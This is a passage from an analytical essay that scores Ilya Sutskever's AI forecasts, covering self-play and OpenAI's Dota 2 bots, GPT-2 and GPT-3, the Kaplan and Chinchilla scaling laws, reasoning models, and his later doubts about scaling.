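Sutskever knew that AI optimists had been wrong before. When Reese reminded him that the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 had hoped to solve AI in a summer, Sutskever explained that the computers of the 1950s were too small to learn anything interesting, but that programs following hand-written rules could soon prove simple theorems in geometry. People saw what a year's work had achieved and concluded that they could do everything. An audience in 2018 could have made the same mistake about ImageNet and Go. Sutskever would presumably have answered that computers were now fast enough, but nobody knew how fast they needed to be.

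The keynote's conclusion is also very hard to refute, because it has no date and no probability. Sutskever would have been right if AGI had arrived in 2021, but even if it hasn't arrived by 2040, he can still say that the possibility was serious in 2018. "Serious" could mean a probability of 3%. Synced quoted the philosopher Vincent Müller using that figure as an example of a risk large enough to justify research on dangerous AI.

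The claim is too vague to score as a forecast, but it was good advice. Unsupervised learning and reasoning, two of the four gaps he acknowledged, have improved greatly, and people who planned in 2018 as though they never would were badly prepared.

### Why he expected so much of self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding success. In self-play, the system competes against copies of itself. Sutskever told Musk on 12 June 2017, under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI", that self-play was "magical". He repeated the explanation to MIT students in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture released on video in April 2018.

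When a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster, the grandmaster wins every game and neither player learns much, because the result hardly depends on what they try. If a player's chance of winning is *p*, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is one half, so results carry the most information when the players are evenly matched. A program playing an equally good copy of itself has about an even chance of winning, however much it improves. Sutskever compared this to a group of children, who find one another's company challenging, and thought a group of superintelligences would too.

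Sutskever saw two further advantages in self-play. Simple rules can require very complex strategies, so the designers get what he called "something out of nothing". Self-play also turns compute into data, because a program can generate as many games as its owners can pay for, while human examples run out.

In the email he concluded that agents would become more intelligent "without bound". That is too strong, because the game limits how much they can learn. Two programs that learn noughts and crosses this way soon draw every game and have nothing left to learn. In a richer game the limit is much further off, but the agents are still only getting better at that game. He was a little more careful in the abstract for a public talk in Toronto, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, where he called the incentive to improve "potentially indefinite".

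Sutskever imagined a society of agents as the route from games to general intelligence. He suggested at MIT that human brains had grown because our ancestors' survival came to depend more on their standing in the tribe than on lions and tigers. Agents that had to deal with one another might likewise develop language, negotiation, trade and politics. He admitted that nobody knew how to make agents trained this way do useful work outside their simulation. His best example of such transfer was a simulated wrestler that could keep its balance against random forces because an opponent had pushed it throughout training. At ScaledML, another conference that spring, he asked whether self-play could lead "all the way" to AGI and called the idea speculative, according to Hart's *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (2018).

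### The Dota 2 record

Dota 2 was OpenAI's main test of self-play. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and players see only the parts of the map near their team's units. Some tournaments also include a simpler one-on-one version.

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk, "We will solve the 1v1 version of the game in 1 month." On 20 July he wrote that the bot was on track to beat all humans in another month. It beat the former world champion Dendi on stage on 11 August, and OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the result that day. The June forecast was right but late, with a delay ratio of 2. If top professionals can stand for "all humans", the July forecast was right and on time, with a ratio of 0.7.

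Sutskever also wrote on 20 July that the bot was "no longer exploitable", which was wrong. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an event where players tried to beat the bot by any means over more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked. In one, a player got dozens of computer-controlled soldiers to chase him around the map until the bot's tower fell.

The day after the Dendi match, Irpan (2017) guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the bot could play only one hero, and only against that same hero. The full game was much harder, and OpenAI spent nearly two more years on it with a system called OpenAI Five.

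| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2017 | SumaiL, the top one-on-one player | Won 6–0 |
| 11 August 2017 | Dendi, one-on-one | Won 2–0 |
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | Won 2–1 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Lost both games |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | 3,193 teams from the public | Won 99.4% of 7,257 games |

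In November 2018, Sutskever listed Dota among the games in which machines could beat professionals. This was true of the one-on-one version, but OpenAI Five had lost to top professionals in the full game less than three months earlier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported that OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

OpenAI Five learned by Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that makes successful actions more likely but limits how much the network changes at each step. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), which Sutskever co-authored, describes the training. The program played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. By the time it beat OG, it had trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, where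 one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. OpenAI (2019) said the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota, and attributed its improvement since the August defeats mainly to eight times as much training compute.

These numbers support Sutskever's belief in scale. The team had expected to need new algorithms for planning over a long game but found that a much larger version of an existing one was enough. By his account, a single one-on-one experiment in June 2017 could use thousands of processor cores. He predicted in his email that month that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger, and a year later OpenAI Five was using 128,000 cores.

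But "something out of nothing" overstates what self-play achieved. Engineers wrote the rules for buying items and rewarded the program for collecting gold and killing enemies as well as for winning. OpenAI reported that a one-on-one bot rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and reached only semi-professional level.

The game was also restricted. Sutskever's 2018 slides listed 18 of about 120 heroes, and the match against OG used 17 of 117. Players could not use items that let one player control several units. OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes, but play with the added heroes had reached only about the 95th percentile of human players when time ran short. The final tournament kept restrictions, although Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that it would use an unrestricted game.

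Dota still went much better than the robot hand, probably in part because the bot competed in the same game it had trained in.

### Shorter timelines inside OpenAI

On 23 April 2018 Shivon Zilis, Musk's adviser, wrote to him about a conversation with Altman. Relaying what Altman had told her, she wrote that the sharp rise in the Dota bot's performance was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). She didn't name Sutskever or anyone else as worried.

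OpenAI later reported that the version of OpenAI Five from that same day was the first to beat its own hand-written bot. It was not yet as good as a team of OpenAI employees, so the people who worried must have been reacting to how fast it was improving. Sutskever had made a similar argument at MIT. The one-on-one bot had gone from random play to beating a world champion in about five months. He argued that if a society of agents could produce general intelligence, and if progress there was as fast as in Dota, the agents' abilities should also rise very quickly.

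He presented this as speculation, and the Dota evidence for it is weak. OpenAI attributed the one-on-one bot's steady improvement to every part of the system, including new features, better algorithms and more compute. Much of the speed therefore came from engineers improving the bot, and a society of agents left to itself would not have had their help.

### Was self-play the path to AGI?

Sutskever's private forecast also relied on self-play, since the time window for AGI in his July 2017 email depended on finding the right algorithm in a "competitive multiagent simulation". In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that self-play was a "credible path" and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it.

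The most general systems so far have come from language models, which learned from text written by people rather than in a simulated society. Sutskever partly foresaw this too. When a student at MIT called the state of language modelling "pretty abysmal", he agreed that it was far from great but said that "simply training bigger, deeper language models will go surprisingly far". That reply has held up better than anything he said about self-play in the lecture itself.

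Reinforcement learning then returned with reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Developers give a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, often in mathematics or programming. The model writes out a long series of steps, a grader scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to good answers more likely. Models trained this way produced most of the striking results in mathematics and programming in 2025 and 2026. Citing posts on Twitter, Sutskever told Patel that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for the initial training on text.

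Sutskever deserves credit for part of this. In 2018 he told audiences that simple reinforcement learning would work on very hard problems if it had enough compute, and it did. A reasoning model also turns compute into data, because it learns from its own attempts.

However, reasoning models usually have no opponent. Whoever chooses their problems sets the difficulty, and Sutskever said in 2025 that, from what he had heard, all the companies had teams producing new training tasks. The models therefore mostly lack the endless supply of well-matched challenges that was his main reason for expecting so much of self-play. They also start with a great deal of human knowledge, while OpenAI Five started from random play.

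By 2025 he had largely given up the stronger claim. He told Patel that self-play as people used to do it was "too narrow" and good mainly for skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought it was now used in a different form, for example when one model looks for mistakes in another's work. This resembles competition, but it is much more limited than a society of agents that invents trade and politics.

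The forecast that competitive self-play would produce AGI by 2025 was wrong. The undated claim that self-play is "a key path" is still open, since a later system may depend on it. So far, self-play has been less important than Sutskever expected.

### "Tens of years"

Sutskever sounded much less urgent when he spoke to Reese in early 2019, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He said computers would match or exceed people in every way in "some number of years, something [like] tens of years, it's unknown". Later in the conversation he spoke of "the far future, many years or decades away".

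The podcast remark is compatible with the keynote. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance within ten years, and thinks thirty years more likely, could honestly make both statements. The remark is harder to reconcile with the July 2017 email, which put AGI between 2023 and 2025, or with Brockman's claim that the two of them could persuade people it might come within ten years. Sutskever may have become more cautious, or he may have stressed the early dates to funders and the late ones to the public. The remark is too vague to score, because "some number of years" rules out almost nothing.

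Film footage of Sutskever helps to show how sincere he was. The Guardian released it in a short film in November 2023, alongside news clips about ChatGPT, so his remarks sound like comments on the AI of that year. But News in Levels' *AI scientist documentary* (2023) dates the interviews to between 2016 and 2019. Sutskever was speaking with Tonje Hessen Schei, who directed a 2019 documentary in which he appears, according to WordDisk's *iHuman (film)*.

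In the footage he says AGI is likely enough to come soon that people should take it seriously, which is almost exactly what he claimed in the keynote. He also says computers for neural networks will become perhaps 100,000 times faster in a small number of years. This matches the upper end of the hardware forecast he sent Musk, which was one of the least accurate forecasts in the emails. He told students at MIT, too, to expect a dramatic increase in processor speed over the next few years.

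He was therefore making the same hardware forecast to people who could not fund OpenAI, which is good evidence that he believed it. Like any public speaker, he still had reasons to sound exciting, and OpenAI was hiring from these audiences. But he also told the MIT students that meta-learning, one of the lecture's two subjects, was "a beautiful idea that doesn't really work", before adding that it "kind of works". The talks are a good guide to which arguments he believed and where he saw their weaknesses, but not to when he expected AGI, because he never gave his audiences a probability.

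## The bet on larger language models: GPT-2, GPT-3 and the statements of 2019–2021

Sutskever put less weight on compute in early 2016 than he did later. On 19 February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He thought big clusters were worth having, but said they "play a less important role" than the people who come up with ideas. On 12 June 2017 he wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". Both messages are in the collection that OpenAI published in December 2024.

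### What changed between 2016 and 2017

The main reason given in the emails is that a big cluster could now speed up a single large experiment. In July 2017 Sutskever gave Musk two examples. Facebook had trained one image-recognition network across 256 GPUs with hardly any loss of efficiency, and Google had used about a hundred times the usual compute to search for a better network design, a job that normally took up researchers' time. OpenAI's Dota bot was also improving as the team added processors.

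So Sutskever changed his mind more about the importance of large computing clusters than about the value of large networks. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled deciding in about 2010 or 2011 that a very big network trained on lots of data "must succeed". His main doubt before AlexNet was whether there would be enough compute. In 2016 he had treated ideas as the bottleneck. By 2017 he still thought they mattered, but he expected researchers to find them once they had the hardware. The June email also included a request for ten times as many GPUs within two months, so he had a practical reason to stress compute.

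An experiment with text may also have influenced Sutskever. In April 2017 he, Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz described a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. When they enlarged it from 500 units to 4,000, one unit began to track whether the reviewer was happy with the product, although nobody had trained it to do so. Sutskever described the result to Fridman as clear evidence that size matters, but he didn't mention it in the emails to Musk.

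### Predicting text with a bigger network

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Sutskever told Fridman that size helps because a small model learns only surface patterns, such as where spaces and capital letters go, while a larger one learns spelling and then grammar. Once the larger model has little left to gain from those, he said, it can predict better only by learning facts and meanings.

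OpenAI bet that it could keep this method, enlarge the network and its training text, and get abilities that nobody had specifically trained for. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-2, an early trial of this bet, set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction without training on any of them. But its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

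In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3 as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the same approach. They gave the model its tasks entirely in text, sometimes with worked examples (typically 10 to 100), without changing its parameters.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes | 570 gigabytes |
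| Questions about a passage (CoQA, out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 with no examples, 85 with several |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4% | 15% with no examples, 30% with several |

The team also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million parameters up. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and faster when the model was given examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers fairly reliably and write short news articles that people had trouble telling from real ones. It was still poor at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

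### The scaling law

By then OpenAI had a quantitative reason to expect GPT-3 to work. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. With plenty of data and training time, they found that

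*L*(*N*) = (*N*c/*N*)^α

where *N* is the number of parameters, *N*c is about 8.8 × 10¹³ and α is about 0.076. This is a power law, so multiplying *N* by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the size of the model cuts it by about 5%.

GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters (*N*) as GPT-2, 175 billion compared with 1.5 billion. The loss given by the formula therefore falls by about 30% (117^(−0.076) ≈ 0.70), from 2.30 for GPT-2 to 1.60 for GPT-3. This means the probability that the model typically gives to the right token doubles, from about 10% (*e*^(−2.30)) to about 20% (*e*^(−1.60)).

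The 30% figure applies only if neither data nor compute limits the model. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Putting that number into Kaplan and colleagues' combined formula for model size and data gives a loss of about 1.73 instead of 1.60, so data did limit the model slightly. The calculation also extrapolates the law to a model more than a hundred times larger than any Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but Brown and colleagues found only small deviations from the trend.

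The scaling law predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do at that loss, so nobody could have predicted GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic from the curve. The reason for the curve's shape is also unclear, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats it as an open question.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that model size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their estimates imply roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. Scaling still worked,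 but OpenAI had used too much of GPT-3's compute on model size and too little on data.

### Who deserves the credit

Sutskever's role in scaling, as recorded in the papers, was smaller than people often suggest when they call it his idea. The GPT-2 paper lists Radford and Jeffrey Wu first, and Dario Amodei and Sutskever last, where senior researchers usually appear. The contribution statement in the GPT-3 paper, which has 31 authors, credits Amodei with designing and leading the research, Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and Radford with first showing that language models can learn from examples in their input. It describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling such models who advised five of the other authors. He is not an author of the scaling-law paper, which Kaplan and McCandlish led with guidance from Amodei.

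The other evidence supports calling Sutskever an "early advocate". He co-authored the 2017 work on reviews and the first GPT paper in 2018, and he told MIT students that year that bigger language models would go "surprisingly far". As head of research, he also had a say in which projects got the compute. But other people did most of the work of measuring the scaling law and then building a working model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a participant at a workshop on GPT-3 compared such models to particle accelerators because building one takes many people with different skills. Sutskever had used the same comparison in 2017 to argue for more hardware.

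### What he said in 2020

Fridman interviewed Sutskever before the pandemic and released the interview in May 2020, about three weeks before the GPT-3 paper. When Fridman asked whether bigger models would continue to show better results in language, Sutskever answered, "Probably." He was right, though cautious given that his colleagues had just measured the trend or were about to publish it. He deserves less credit for foresight here than for his remark at MIT two years earlier, because he had this inside knowledge.

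He also said that people were "still massively underestimating deep learning", and that every year they thought it had reached its peak, only for it to go further. He had used the same reasoning from past success in the 2018 keynote. It could have failed at any point, but the following six years proved him right.

In his most impressive answer, he said he thought the networks that would one day reason might be very similar to those of 2020, "maybe a little bit more recurrent, maybe a little bit deeper". A recurrent network feeds its earlier results back into itself. Most of today's reasoning models are still transformers, but they do something similar by writing out intermediate steps and then reading them. As a test of reasoning, he suggested writing really good code or proving hard theorems, and said that if a system proved an unproven theorem, "then it's hard to argue you don't reason".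 AI passed that test in 2026. His prediction was right, but it has no delay ratio because he set no date.

Sutskever also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a single architecture might one day handle both vision and language, which then used different kinds of network. That October, Google researchers showed that a transformer could match the best image-recognition networks. He had only called this possible, so it counts for less than a firm prediction would.

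When asked what it would take to build AGI, Sutskever said deep learning "plus maybe another small idea", and he expected self-play to be one of the ideas. It is not yet known whether he was right.

Sutskever was wrong about when AI would impress the public. He said people would start to be impressed once AI "starts to really move the needle on the GDP", but ChatGPT impressed millions of people in late 2022, when AI had hardly affected GDP. Three years later he told Patel that AI's economic impact still seemed "dramatically behind" its test scores.

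### Forecasts for 2021

At the end of 2020, Sutskever wrote a forecast for *The Batch*, a newsletter edited by Andrew Ng. He expected language models to start learning about the visual world in 2021, and he expected the next generation of models to create and edit images from written instructions. On 5 January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and DALL·E, which generates images from text.

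The prediction came true on time, but Sutskever must have known the results when he wrote the piece, so it was hardly a forecast. He co-wrote the papers on both systems, and training the largest version of one of CLIP's image networks took 18 days on 592 GPUs.

In the same article he made a riskier prediction, that the best models of 2021 would make those of 2020 look dull and simple-minded. The claim is too vague to score as a whole, but it was true of programming. OpenAI's Codex, released in August 2021, solved 29% of a set of short coding problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. For most other uses, GPT-3 and its close relatives remained OpenAI's best public models all year, and few users would have called the 2020 models simple-minded by comparison.

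On the day of the announcement he told *MIT Technology Review* that, in the long run, models would understand both text and images, and that they would understand language better because they could see what words mean. The first prediction came true by 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 could take images as input. The second is still open. DeepSeek's R1 handled only text, yet it was one of the strongest language models in the world when it came out in January 2025, so images can't have been essential for strong language ability.

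### How far scaling went

GPT-4 is the clearest evidence that language models kept improving with scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute to train it as to train GPT-3. GPT-4 scored 86% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, up from GPT-3's 44%. Later models built on this approach won programming contests and proved theorems.

Some large gains came from changes in training rather than size, though. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model up to then. It solved 37% of the problems on a hard school mathematics contest, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, an earlier general-purpose model. But o3-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement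 learning to reason, solved 87%.

The bet that larger language models would keep getting better, and would gain abilities nobody had trained for, came true on time. In 2020 Sutskever did not make the much stronger claim that scaling up text prediction would be enough for AGI, and he still allowed that another idea might be needed.

### His later doubts

In spring 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever told Patel that the current approach would go "really, really far" but was quite likely not the form AGI would take. He also expected training text to run out one day. He said hardware, which had dominated his emails in 2017, was "just not an issue".

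In November 2025 he went further, telling Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and that AI was now returning to research. He said companies had liked scaling as a low-risk investment because more data and compute reliably gave a better model. But data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder (2025) reported that he soon clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing.

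In much of this, Sutskever limits his earlier claim without withdrawing it. He had told Fridman in 2020 that many breakthroughs would not need a huge amount of compute, but that building systems "which actually do things" would. He made the same distinction in 2025, when he said that AlexNet had used two GPUs and that no experiment in the original transformer paper had used more than 64 GPUs, but that the best system would still need far more. Testifying at the Musk trial in May 2026, he compared the gain from compute to the difference between an ant and a cat, so he evidently still thought compute mattered a great deal.

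Sutskever later came to think that more was missing for AGI than he had suggested in 2020, when he thought it was perhaps one small idea. By 2025 he said the missing piece was a system that learns as reliably as a person, which "we don't know how to build".

His circumstances had changed as well. In 2017 he was asking a donor for GPUs. In 2025 he was running Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised $3 billion but had much less money for computing than its largest rivals, and he argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the maximum scale. Both views suited his position at the time, which is a reason to check them against results rather than rely on his authority. So far the results give little support to his "peter out" prediction. In the year after the interview, AI progress in mathematics and programming was faster than ever. But much of it came from reinforcement learning, which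 Sutskever had described as a different kind of scaling, so his doubt hasn't been settled.

### What the models show that his words don't

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, nearly five times as much as OpenAI Five had used by the time it beat the Dota champions. OpenAI could have used those resources for something else, so GPT-3 is better evidence of conviction than any of Sutskever's interviews. But it is evidence about OpenAI as a whole, and it doesn't show how confident he was compared with Amodei or Radford. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI expected the bet to succeed, since a company may fund a project that will probably fail if the potential payoff is large enough.

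The bet also looks more deliberate now than it did at the time, because it succeeded. Sutskever's June 2017 update to Musk has sections on Dota, robotics, learning new games quickly and self-play, but none on language models, although the paper on Amazon reviews had come out only two months earlier. OpenAI also spent substantial money on games and robots, and later closed both projects. If GPT-2 had failed, few people would now remember Sutskever's answer to a student's question about language models at MIT.
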